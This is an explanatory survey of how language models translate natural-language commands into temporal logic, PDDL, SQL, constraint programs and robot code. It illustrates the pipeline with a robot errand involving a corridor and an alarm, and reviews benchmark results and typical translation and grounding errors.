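# Language models that translate instructions into temporal logic, planning languages and code

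## How the pipeline works and where it can fail

A formal language is a notation with exact rules for grammar and meaning. Examples include programming languages, the query languages used to retrieve database records, and the logics engineers use to specify what a machine must and must not do. Few people write any of these fluently, so researchers have spent decades building software that translates ordinary English into them. Since 2022, that software has usually been a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given.

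Translating an instruction into formal text is useful because an ordinary program can then process it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, a checker tests whether a course of action breaks a rule, and an interpreter runs a query or a program. These tools follow fixed rules and need no language model.

Most of the examples use the command "Fetch the sample from the storeroom, then go to the lab, and stay out of the corridor until the alarm is off." Suppose a wheeled robot in a research building receives it at its charging dock while the alarm is ringing. A door connects the dock to the storeroom, and the corridor connects the storeroom to the lab.

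### From the sentence to the robot

The pipeline starts with a sentence, called the instruction. The translator, which is the language model together with its prompt and any tools it can use, turns the instruction into formal text. This text may be a query, a program or a specification, which states what a system must do or must never do. A planner, checker or interpreter then processes the text, and an action follows. For example, a robot drives off or stays where it is, or a database returns an answer.

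Many translators divide their part of this work into further steps. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates four steps that earlier papers had often combined. Lifting replaces the concrete phrases with placeholders, so the running example becomes something like "prop_1, then prop_2, and no prop_3 until prop_4". Translation turns this into a formula, using only the logic of words like "then" and "until", whatever the placeholders stand for. Grounding ties each symbol to something in the world, such as prop_3 to a region on the robot's map and prop_4 to a signal from the alarm panel. Verification checks the finished formula against a sequence of states.

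### Formulas, planning files, queries and programs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, is a language for describing sequences of states. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as `in_lab`. Formulas can also include logical connectives, such as ∧ ("and") and ¬ ("not"), and temporal operators, which specify when the propositions hold.

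| Operator | Written | Holds at moment *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at moment *i* + 1 |
| eventually | F p | p holds at *i* or at some later moment |
| always | G p | p holds at *i* and at every later moment |
| until | p U q | q holds at some moment *k*, either *i* or later, and p holds at every moment from *i* up to but not including *k* |

The running command could then read:

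```
F (has_sample ∧ F in_lab)
∧ (¬in_corridor U alarm_off)
```

The first line requires a moment at which the robot has the sample and, at that moment or later, a moment at which it is in the lab. The second keeps the robot out of the corridor until the alarm is off. (This is one of several formulas that the sentence could mean. It counts a run in which the alarm never stops as a failure, for instance.)

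A formula holds or fails for a whole sequence. Each state in the sequence is the set of atomic propositions that are true at that moment, and the sequence satisfies the formula if the formula holds at moment 0. Take this run:

```
0  dock                     { }
1  storeroom                { has_sample }
2  storeroom, alarm stops   { has_sample, alarm_off }
3  corridor                 { has_sample, alarm_off, in_corridor }
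4  lab, and stays there     { has_sample, alarm_off, in_lab }
```

The run satisfies both lines. The robot has the sample at moment 1 and is in the lab at moment 4, and it does not enter the corridor before the alarm stops at moment 2. If it had entered the corridor at moment 2 with the alarm still ringing, nothing it did later could have made the run satisfy both lines.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a task in two files. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, give the standard account: the domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can be true or false, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects; the problem file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. An action in the domain file looks like this:

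```
(:action move :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (linked ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

The problem file for the running command would include these lines:

```
(:init (robot-at dock) (sample-at storeroom) (alarm-on))
(:goal (and (robot-at lab) (carrying sample)))
```

A planner works out a list of moves from the two files. The goal describes only the final state, so it leaves out the rule about the corridor. That rule has to be written elsewhere, perhaps as an extra precondition for entering the corridor or as one of the constraints on whole trajectories that a 2006 version of PDDL introduced. The alarm is a separate problem because classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts, and here somebody else switches the alarm off.

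SQL, the common query language for databases, enters the example if the storeroom holds forty samples and the robot needs the right one.

```
SELECT sample_id, shelf FROM samples
WHERE room = 'storeroom' AND status = 'requested';
```

SELECT names the columns to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE sets a condition that each returned row must meet. The database engine applies the condition literally, so if the table records the storeroom as "B-014", the query runs without an error but returns no rows.

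A code policy is a program written by a language model that controls a robot or other system when it runs. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a model write short Python programs that call two kinds of ready-made function, one for perception ("is there an apple in view?") and one for movement. For the running command such a program might be:

```
robot.pick_up("sample", room="storeroom")
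while not alarm_is_off():
    robot.wait()
robot.go_to("lab")
```

This program works in the building described above. If the corridor also lay between the dock and the storeroom, the program's first line would send the robot through it while the alarm was ringing. The program respects the rule only because of the floor plan, whereas the LTL formula encodes the rule itself. Liang and colleagues screen each program before running it, but they check only for import statements, special variables that begin with a double underscore, and calls to two Python functions that execute further code, so a program that drives the robot into the corridor would pass.

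### Where meaning gets lost

A solver, meaning a planner or a checker, is exact only with respect to the formal text it receives. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) describe three inputs to planning with LTL: the formula, a model of how the robot's state changes with each control input, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the atomic propositions that hold in it. From these, a planner can compute a controller under which every run from the chosen starting states satisfies the formula. The user's intent is not an input, so if the translator swaps `in_lab` and `in_corridor`, the planner can produce a controller that satisfies the formula but carries out the wrong task.

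Schön and colleagues' own translator can produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. A small classifier chooses among permitted answers to questions about the instruction (must the robot avoid a place, and which one?), and a fixed routine assembles the formula from those answers, whereas a language model would generate it symbol by symbol. This method guarantees that every formula is well formed, but Schön and colleagues can only estimate by testing how likely a formula is to be faithful, that is, to mean what the instruction meant.

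A user's instruction can leave out part of what the user wants. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to look at pictures of a robot's behaviour and write a one-sentence command that would produce it. When the pictures showed a robot heading for the green room and avoiding the yellow one, workers often named the rooms to pass through and never mentioned yellow. Even a perfect translation of such a command contains no rule about the yellow room. The researchers relabelled these commands by hand with formulas that matched what the workers had written.

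The next step that can fail is translation. Some of the formulas from Gopalan and colleagues' system had the right structure but swapped the locations, so the robot would avoid its destination and drive to the room it should have avoided. Smaller errors are harder to notice. In their table of sample commands, "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" is paired with a formula whose second half is, in the notation used here, ¬G red. This means "not always in the red room", so a robot that drives straight through the red room satisfies it. The correct formula for avoiding the room is G ¬red. The error may be only a misprint in the paper, but a planner given the formula as printed could not correct it.

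Grounding can fail even when the translation is correct. English and colleagues measured the steps separately in three invented settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and a set of traffic lights. With the placeholders already in place, the best translator produced the right formula every time in all three. Matching the placeholders to conditions in the setting went much worse. In the warehouse, the best setup got every match right for only 13% of sentences. From end to end, the best combination scored between 46% and 60%. Those scores nearly match the paper's results on a looser test, in which a formula passes if it accepts one good run and rejects one bad one, which would explain how they can exceed 13%. The models that did the grounding were small and are now old (the newest was GPT-4.1-mini), and the sentences are oddly worded, with a bench called a "long chair". The percentages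 are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform in a real warehouse. They are better evidence that grounding needs to be tested too, since a test on placeholders alone would have given a perfect score.

Code policies have the same weakness. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, "move backwards" becomes a velocity of 0.1 along the x axis. If a robot's x axis points forwards, which is a common convention, the same line drives it forwards.

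The model of the world may also lack facts that the instruction depends on. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from employees of their company, mostly from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the goals had no correct translation, for instance because the domain file lacked a needed fact or the wording was too vague, and the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 were correct on 92% to 96% of the goals, and only one of their 540 answers contained invalid syntax, but 18 answers gave a goal when no correct one existed. This error was more common with an earlier prompt, before the researchers added examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. The same error could occur with the running command if the domain file has no fact about alarms. The closest goal the translator can write is to be in the lab with the sample, and a planner will produce a plan that goes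 through the corridor immediately.

The last stage is execution, where a robot can violate a command even if the formula is a fair translation of it. Gopalan and colleagues used a variant of LTL in which "always" covers only a randomly chosen stretch of time, because this made planning manageable when actions have uncertain results. In simulation, their robot had to put every block except the red ones into a bin. It left the red blocks alone at first, but began to pick them up after about five to ten blocks had appeared, because the period covered by "always" had ended. Physical robots also have more ordinary failures, such as a wheel that slips or a camera that misses the corridor sign.

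### From hand-written grammars to prompted models

In 2008, Kress-Gazit and colleagues produced robot controllers from structured English, a small set of sentence patterns that a hand-written grammar maps to LTL. Gopalan and colleagues replaced the grammar with a sequence-to-sequence network, then the standard design in machine translation, and trained it on pairs of commands and formulas. Its accuracy ranged from 86% to 96% depending on the data, but was much lower on formulas absent from the training pairs. From 2022 on, prompting replaced training. Liang and colleagues put a few commands and matching programs into the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and it wrote programs for new commands.

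One argument for translating instructions into logic was good in 2018 but is weaker today. The alternatives then mapped a sentence directly to a list of actions or to a goal state. Gopalan and colleagues explain why neither copes well with an order such as "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen": the list of actions has no fixed limit on its length, and a goal state leaves out the route. A current language model can read the whole command in the running example, take the corridor and the alarm into account, and issue the robot's moves one at a time, which raises the question of what a formal step still adds.

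Translating a command into a formal language produces a text that a person or a program can examine before the robot moves, and a rule that applies in the same way to every action. The translation also introduces errors, such as the reversed rooms or the missing alarm, and most of them trigger no warning. A model that acts directly on the command can misread it too, and leaves less to inspect. Deciding whether the formal step helps therefore requires tests that compare the mistakes it introduces with the mistakes it catches, using the same model acting on the plain sentence as the baseline.

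## Deciding whether to translate, and into which language

The first decision is whether to translate the command at all. The alternative is direct planning, in which the language model writes the plan itself, with no specification and no solver. A few years ago this was barely practical because the plans were so often wrong.

### Can the model do the planning?

Between 2022 and 2024, many studies reported that language models could not plan. The usual test was Blocksworld, a decades-old puzzle in which a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time. Models proposed illegal moves, and they did far worse when researchers replaced words like "stack" with nonsense, which suggested that they were recalling familiar text rather than tracking what each move changed. A 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning in LLM-modulo frameworks", argued that models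 can still propose plans as long as an outside checker tests them.

Models that reason at length before answering did better, but not well enough to replace a planner. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models dating from June 2024 to February 2025 the PDDL files for 93 problems from past planning competitions. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode each solved 63.4% of them, the highest score among the models. Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, failed on only two. On some problems, o1 stopped without a plan and reported that none existed.

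Results from the next generation of models overturned the claim. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The tasks are hard, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the benchmark behind many of the earlier findings. Each model received the domain file, the problem file, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. VAL, a program that steps through a plan and checks every precondition and the goal, validated each answer. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

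Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA (204), the planner that earlier studies used as their baseline. Of the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Scorpion Maidu | Best of the three planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
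| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 | 34 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 | 38 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 | 253 |

The lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. Gemini is far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where a few actions repeat, and far behind in Rovers. Running all three planners on every task would solve at least 253 tasks. It is fairer to describe Gemini as roughly as good as a planner than as better, though that is still far from being unable to plan.

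The scrambled column shows scores from a repeat of the old nonsense-word test, with a random string in place of every name. Names don't affect a planner, so its score stays the same. Gemini lost 14 tasks. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so those two relied much more on familiar words. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four domains, where it lost only seven tasks in total.

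The planners need far less computing power than the language models. They ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the planners use orders of magnitude less energy and time. They tested only whether a model finds any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners remain clearly ahead at it.

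For a system that starts from an English sentence, the more important limit is that Corrêa and colleagues gave every model PDDL. The models had to plan but not translate, so the result doesn't show whether a model would write a correct domain file, or plan as well from a loosely worded command. VAL needs the PDDL too. Suppose an engineer writes a domain file for the research building once, and the language model plans directly for each new command. VAL can catch a plan that goes through a wall, but it will pass a plan that crosses the corridor during the alarm unless someone has also formalized that rule. Direct planning therefore avoids translating each command only when the rules stay the same from one command to the next.

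A small translator paired with a solver can be more consistent across domains than a language model that plans directly. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that wrote PDDL for the Fast Downward planner. Direct planning did about as well in Zenotravel, a travel domain, but much worse in Blocksworld with scrambled names. The test compares whole systems, since only the translator had a solver to search for plans.

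### Tasks with durations and parallel actions

The competition domains ignore the clock and allow one action at a time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, studied tasks in which actions take different lengths of time and can overlap, as in cooking a meal. Their tasks begin as ordinary English, so translation is part of the test. They ran Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which are all fairly light models, in three set-ups:

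- The model plans directly, listing the steps, their durations and their order, and works out the shortest total time.
- The model writes PDDL2.1, a 2003 extension of PDDL with durations, for a planner called OPTIC.
- The model writes a constraint program for Google's solver CP-SAT. A constraint program lists unknowns, here the start time of each action, and the conditions they must meet. The solver finds values that meet them all and finish as early as possible.

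The largest test has 600 tasks of 5 to 100 actions each. Zhang and colleagues generated random networks of dependencies and had Gemini 3 Flash describe each one as an everyday job. Makespan accuracy measures only whether the total time, from the first start to the last finish, is right. Plan accuracy also requires the plan to contain every action and respect every stated ordering.

| Method | Plan accuracy, 5 actions | Plan accuracy, 100 actions | Plan accuracy, all sizes | Makespan accuracy, all sizes |
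|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 96% | 5% | 40% | 43% |
| PDDL2.1 and OPTIC | 13% | 0% | 5% | 44% |
| Constraint program and CP-SAT | 93% | 83% | 94% | 98% |

With the same models and the same sentences, the choice of formal language determined whether translation helped or hurt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how each language expresses that step 2 comes before step 4. A constraint program needs only a single condition on two start times. In PDDL2.1, the model has to invent a fact such as `s2_done`, make it an effect of step 2 and a precondition of step 4, and include it in the goal. A mistake in any of these changes the task without necessarily causing an error.

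One example is a recipe for chocolate cake. In GPT-5-mini's PDDL2.1 file, baking could not start until the oven was hot and the pans were greased. The instructions did not require this, and it lengthened the schedule from 53 minutes to 62. Most cooks would also wait, but the reference answer puts the cake in while the oven is still heating, because the recipe came from a random network and the score rewards keeping to the text.

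The 5% plan score for PDDL2.1 may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues report that 99.5% of the PDDL files had an incomplete goal, but the example goal they print does require all five steps, using a different predicate from the one they looked for. The 44% makespan accuracy suggests that more of these files were usable than the plan score implies, although a file can also give the right makespan if it omits an ordering constraint that doesn't affect the total time.

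A further experiment shows that PDDL2.1's low accuracy came almost entirely from the difficulty of writing it rather than from limits on what it can express. The model first wrote a plain list of actions, durations and orderings, and a fixed program converted the list into either language. Plan accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79% for PDDL2.1 and from 83% to 93% for CP-SAT. Nearly all of the CP-SAT gain came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had scored only 48% when it wrote the constraint program directly. The same model scored 97% in the main test, so results for a single model can vary widely between runs. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, accuracy was 100% for CP-SAT and 84% for PDDL2.1, with the remaining failures caused by the conversion or by OPTIC.

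Direct planning collapsed partly because many answers were missing or broke the required format, 77% of them at 100 actions. The two translation methods had up to three chances to repair a rejected file, while direct planning apparently had none. Results also differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash was down to 52% at ten actions, while Qwen still got 62% at seventy. Corrêa and colleagues saw stronger models write valid plans of several hundred steps, so a stronger model might also stay accurate at much greater lengths on these tasks, but neither study tested that.

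Real jobs also change partway through. Zhang and colleagues built 140 kitchen tasks with limited equipment, some of which involve several robots. They then built a second version of the tasks in which new orders, deadlines or breakdowns arrive during the work. Average plan accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Fixed task | Task changes during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 39.8% | 23.9% |
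| PDDL2.1 and OPTIC | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| CP-SAT, whole program rewritten after each change | 98.8% | 46.1% |
| CP-SAT, targeted repair | – | 84.5% |

Rewriting the whole program when a task changes can cause mistakes about actions already under way. In one case, the task changed while a potato was boiling. GPT-5-mini correctly made the mashing wait for the boiling, but it referred to the boiling as a new action that its program never defined, so the format check rejected the program. With targeted repair, ordinary code keeps the finished actions unchanged and preserves the start times of the running ones, the model writes only the conditions that the change introduces, and CP-SAT reschedules the rest. The gains varied widely by model. GPT-5-mini went from 25% to 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 4% to 84%, while Gemini 3 Flash, already at 84%, gained two points. On the easiest changing tasks,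 direct planning scored 79%, compared with 70% for a rewritten CP-SAT program.

These kitchens suit CP-SAT rather well. On an older benchmark of ten kitchen tasks, where the plan must also track the robot's position and whether its hand is empty, CP-SAT and direct planning both scored zero, and PDDL2.1 averaged 17.5%. The scheduling format could not represent these facts. Zhang and colleagues then removed them from their own kitchens to isolate the scheduling problem. That is a reasonable way to study scheduling, but the 98.8% result does not predict performance for a robot that has to move around and pick things up.

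### One more sentence in the instruction

The corridor rule in the running command adds a condition to an otherwise simple errand. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how such conditions affect both approaches. They paired a hand-written constraint with each of 100 Blocksworld problems and 100 problems from CoinCollector, a game of walking through rooms to find a coin. A constraint could alter the starting state or the goal, restrict the actions (after the red block, move the yellow one), or restrict every state along the way (no stack may exceed a given height). The researchers used VAL to check the resulting plans against PDDL in which they had encoded the constraint by hand.

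Seven models either planned directly or wrote a specification in PDDL, PDDL3 (the version with constraints on whole trajectories), LTL, or code for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. In the "edit" procedure, the model first wrote a specification without the constraint and then added it, with up to three attempts to fix errors the tools reported. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored as follows.

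| Method | Blocksworld, without → with constraint | CoinCollector, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 98% → 59% | 93% → 57% |
| PDDL, written in one go | 97% → 60% | 90% → 52% |
| PDDL, edited and repaired | 97% → 76% | 88% → 57% |
| PDDL3, edited and repaired | 100% → 74% | 92% → 59% |
| SMT, edited and repaired | 43% → 26% | 64% → 46% |
| LTL, written in one go | not tested | 97% → 36% |

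Adding a one-sentence rule lowered scores by 17 to 61 points. Part of the drop may arise because some of the constrained problems have no solution and the score counts only plans that VAL accepts. Even so, with either approach, a model that solves the plain puzzle almost perfectly may not follow an added rule.

In Blocksworld, translation beat direct planning only when the model added the constraint in a separate step. That step alone raised Gemini's score from 60% to 74%, and error messages added two more points. In CoinCollector, Gemini's edited PDDL tied with its direct plans, and the other six models all did better by planning directly. Translation's advantage was largest when the researchers replaced the names in Blocksworld with placeholders. Adding a constraint there lowered Gemini's score from 88% to 25% with direct plans and from 100% to 55% with edited PDDL. With 50 blocks, the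 two methods scored about the same under constraints, at 42% and 43%.

Expressive power was a poor guide to the choice of language. "Visit the corridor before the pantry" is one short formula in LTL, `¬pantry U corridor`, while Huang and colleagues needed three new predicates, a new precondition on moving and a new effect to express it in PDDL. Yet LTL scored far lower than PDDL on problems with constraints. LTL suits rules about places, but a rule such as "only move south" has no short form when the atomic propositions name rooms and not moves, so the model has to write out a condition for every room. Huang and colleagues tested LTL only on CoinCollector, because its actions are simple enough to describe in LTL, and left out constraints on the starting state. PDDL3 has built-in constraint syntax, but most models still did worse with it than with plain PDDL. Huang and colleagues found more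 syntax errors in the PDDL3 output and suspect that the models' training data contained too little PDDL3.

### Translating part of the task

Some systems formalise only the part of the task where exactness is useful. A delivery company has thousands of tasks that differ only in detail, and asking a large model to plan each one would be slow and expensive. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) have the model write one Python program for a whole PDDL domain. The program receives the current state and a list of the actions the domain file allows in that state, and it picks one. If it picks something else, a wrapper substitutes a random allowed action. Any plan that reaches the goal is therefore valid under the domain file, although the program may never reach the goal. On ten competition domains, this approach solved more problems than classical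 planners did with the same time and memory.

No one can write a complete starting state for a home that the robot has only partly seen. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model translate the instruction into a list of conditions that must hold at the end, such as a mug being on a table. The robot also uses this list to decide which objects to look for. Once it has found them, a search program works out the actions, using Python functions that the model wrote beforehand to predict what each action does. In simulated homes, TESS completed 85% of tasks, against 55% for ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each action directly after seeing the result of the last. With unfamiliar objects, the scores were 71% and 22%. On unfamiliar kinds of task, TESS reached 75%, as did a direct method that had a full description of the home. An error in the Python functions produces a wrong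 plan, just as a mistranslated goal would.

### Choosing a language

A validator can confirm that a particular plan works, but not that no faster plan exists or that the task is impossible, so a user who needs either of those answers needs a solver. Formalizing a rule may also be useful even when the model plans well, because a runtime check can then block a forbidden action whatever the plan was. Otherwise, the choice depends mostly on the kind of task and on how much trusted formal text already exists.

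| Kind of task | Fitting language | What it cannot express, or expresses badly | When direct planning with validation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a final state through single actions, such as sorting or delivery | PDDL | Rules about the route, unless someone adds facts to record it; changes that the robot does not cause; durations | Someone has already written a domain file that they trust, and any valid plan will do |
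| Rules of order or avoidance, such as the corridor rule | LTL, together with a model of the robot's moves | Clock times and quantities; rules about moves, when the propositions name only places | The rule is permanent and a person has checked its formula |
| Steps with durations, parallel work or shared equipment | A constraint program for CP-SAT | In the format that Zhang and colleagues used, the robot's position and what it is holding | The task has few actions and a late finish does little harm |
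| Conditions on amounts and counts | SMT | Plans longer than a number of steps fixed in advance; actions and their effects are not built in | A short, trusted program can test the finished plan |
| Many tasks of one kind | A PDDL domain file and one program that picks the actions | Anything missing from the domain file | The tasks are few enough that the model's cost for each plan does not matter |
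| Errands in a partly unseen home | Conditions on the final state, with a search program | Rules about how the robot gets there | The robot sees the result of each action and can undo a mistake |

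## Translating commands into temporal logic

Most translators that write LTL follow the steps introduced earlier, from lifting to grounding, and each step can change what the command means.

### From phrases to a formula

Before lifting, the translator has to find the phrases that name propositions. The running command has four: "fetch the sample from the storeroom", "go to the lab", "the corridor" and "the alarm is off". The remaining steps look like this:

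```
lifted      prop_1, then prop_2, and stay out of prop_3 until prop_4
translated  F (prop_1 ∧ F prop_2) ∧ (¬prop_3 U prop_4)
grounded    F (has_sample ∧ F in_lab) ∧ (¬in_corridor U alarm_off)
```

The lifted sentence could also be about traffic lights or an email server. A model that has learned to translate lifted sentences in one field can therefore translate them in another, which is the main reason for lifting.

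Finding the right phrases to replace is difficult. If the translator picks out "stay out of the corridor" instead of just "the corridor", then prop_3 already contains the prohibition, and a formula that also negates prop_3 requires the robot to enter the corridor. English and colleagues included an action called "avoid" in the search-and-rescue part of their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to provoke this confusion. Repeated mentions of the same thing are also difficult. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there." Here "it" needs the same placeholder as "the asset", and "there" needs the same one as the avenue.

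The propositions available for grounding can be too coarse. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to draw up 352 propositions for translating Virginia's driving laws. One of those laws describes several kinds of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. Its translation was G ¬ego_aggressive_driving, which leaves the definition of aggressive driving entirely to whoever writes the code that detects it.

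### Three formulas for the corridor clause

Lifting also discards information that the translator may need. "Until prop_4" doesn't reveal whether prop_4 can become false again, and an alarm that has stopped can start again. The clause "stay out of the corridor until the alarm is off" has at least three plausible formulas:

```
strong until   ¬in_corridor U alarm_off
weak until     ¬in_corridor W alarm_off
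whenever       G (¬alarm_off → ¬in_corridor)
```

The strong until is the operator U defined earlier, so the alarm must eventually stop. The weak until drops that condition. The formula p W q means (p U q) ∨ G p, so the alarm may ring forever as long as the robot never enters. Both formulas stop restricting the robot once the alarm has been off for a single moment. The third formula continues to apply and requires the robot to be outside the corridor whenever the alarm is on.

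| What happens | Strong until | Weak until | Whenever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm stops for good, then the robot enters | holds | holds | holds |
| The robot enters before the alarm has ever stopped | fails | fails | fails |
| The alarm never stops and the robot never enters | fails | holds | holds |
| The alarm stops and starts again, then the robot enters | holds | holds | fails |

In the building described earlier, the choice between strong and weak until doesn't affect whether the whole command succeeds. The robot can reach the lab only through the corridor, so if the alarm never stops, the errand fails under either formula. With a second route across the yard, the robot could reach the lab even if the alarm never stopped. The errand would then count as a success under the weak until but as a failure under the strong one, because of an alarm that the robot doesn't control.

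The "whenever" formula is probably closest to what a safety officer would want, but it has an awkward case of its own. If the alarm starts while the robot is inside the corridor, the robot has broken the rule without doing anything. A rule about entering avoids this:

```
G (¬in_corridor → X (alarm_off ∨ ¬in_corridor))
```

If the robot is outside now, then at the next moment either it must still be outside or the alarm must be off. This version also has a gap, because a robot that is inside when the alarm starts may stay there indefinitely. The person who gave the command has most likely not considered these details.

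Researchers don't agree on how to translate "until". Schön and colleagues use the strong until for "avoid until", but note that Dwyer and colleagues' standard 1999 catalogue of specification patterns uses the weak one. Saha and colleagues' system produced a weak until for a law that requires drivers to pull over and stay stopped until an emergency vehicle has passed, so a driver complies even if the vehicle never passes. Benchmarks usually have one reference answer per sentence, so other readings count as errors.

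### Prompted models and small trained models

Few-shot prompting is the simplest method. The prompt explains the notation, lists the available propositions and gives a few solved examples, and the model writes the formula for a new sentence. Because the prompt contains ordinary words such as "alarm", the model can use what it learned about alarms in training. Results depend heavily on the model. Schön and colleagues prompted 20 open models of up to 9 billion parameters this way, and none got more than 57.5% of the formulas right on any of three benchmarks.

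Until recently, small models trained on lifted text did better. NL2TL, which Yongchao Chen and others published in 2023, has GPT-3.5 replace the phrases with placeholders. T5, a small model of the kind used for machine translation, then turns the lifted sentence into a lifted formula, and the phrases go back in at the end. Lang2LTL, which Liu and others published in the same year, also grounds the phrases. A language model picks out the expressions that refer to places, and the system uses embeddings to compare each one with descriptions of the landmarks on a map. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. The system matches "the room with the freezers" to the landmark with the most similar description, which may not be the right room.

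A general language model that lifts a sentence has to write it out again, and may change it in the process. In one case, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", and with it the operator F. GraFT, proposed by English, Simon and colleagues, avoids this by using BERT, which reads the whole sentence and gives each word a number. Zero marks a word that belongs to no proposition, and any other number identifies the word's proposition, so the wording cannot change. After training on a single dataset, BERT labelled 98.6% and 97.4% of the sentences in two others correctly, compared with 96.2% and 94.7% for GPT-4. On sentences joined together to contain 11 to 15 propositions, GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 70%, while BERT's stayed above 95%.

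GraFT then uses T5 to write the formula, but with a restriction. A language model gives every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. GraFT sets the score of every token that the grammar of temporal logic forbids at that point to minus infinity. Directly after ¬, for instance, the symbol ∧ is impossible. If V is the set of tokens that remain, the probability of a token *v* in V becomes

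```
p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),   where the sum runs over all u in V
```

and every other token has probability zero. Of T5's roughly 32,000 tokens, between 1 and 20 remain at each step. GraFT applies the same restriction during training, so the model doesn't spend effort on learning to avoid tokens that the grammar already excludes. The paper includes a proof that the restriction can never increase the training loss, −log p(*y*) for the correct token *y*. This is true because the sum has fewer terms, but it is weak support for the method, since the loss falls even for a model that has learned nothing. The accuracy figures are better evidence.

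On three older datasets, GraFT beat NL2TL at end-to-end translation by an average of 5.49 percentage points. With 2,000 training examples, it scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. But these datasets are repetitive. The largest has 11,153 different sentences but only 188 different formulas, and the smallest has 2,130 sentences and 39 formulas, so most of the structures in the test also appear in the training data.

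GraFT's other headline figure is an average gain of 14.06 points on data from outside the training domain, but six of the nine results in that average come from datasets that were also used for training. The researchers trained on two datasets at a time and tested on all three. In the three results where the test dataset was not used for training, GraFT scored 63.2%, 41.1% and 21.2%. These scores are on average 9.2 points better than NL2TL's, but at the lowest, GraFT still mistranslated almost four in five commands.

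### Building the formula from fixed parts

Other methods have the model write something that is easier to get right than a formula, and ordinary code does the rest. With LTLCodeGen, which Rabiei and colleagues published in 2025, the model writes a program whose function calls assemble the formula. In that style, the corridor clause might be:

```
until(negate(ap("in_corridor")), ap("alarm_off"))
```

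Each function returns a complete, correctly bracketed part of a formula, so any program that runs produces a well-formed formula. Models are also trained on far more Python than LTL. But the formula can still have the wrong meaning, because a program that swaps the two arguments of `until` also runs without error.

Long technical requirements are harder to translate than commands because they contain many nested conditions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems. When asked for a formula directly, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but often combined them incorrectly, and it got only 49 of the 112 formulas right.

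Their system, Req2LTL, has the model take the requirement apart instead:

1. The model decides on the scope of the whole requirement, such as "always" or "in valid mode".
2. It splits the rest at temporal words and at connectives such as "if" and "until", and repeats this until each piece is a single proposition.
3. It rewrites each proposition in a fixed form with a variable, a relation and a value.
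4. An ordinary program checks the resulting tree and converts it into LTL by fixed rules.

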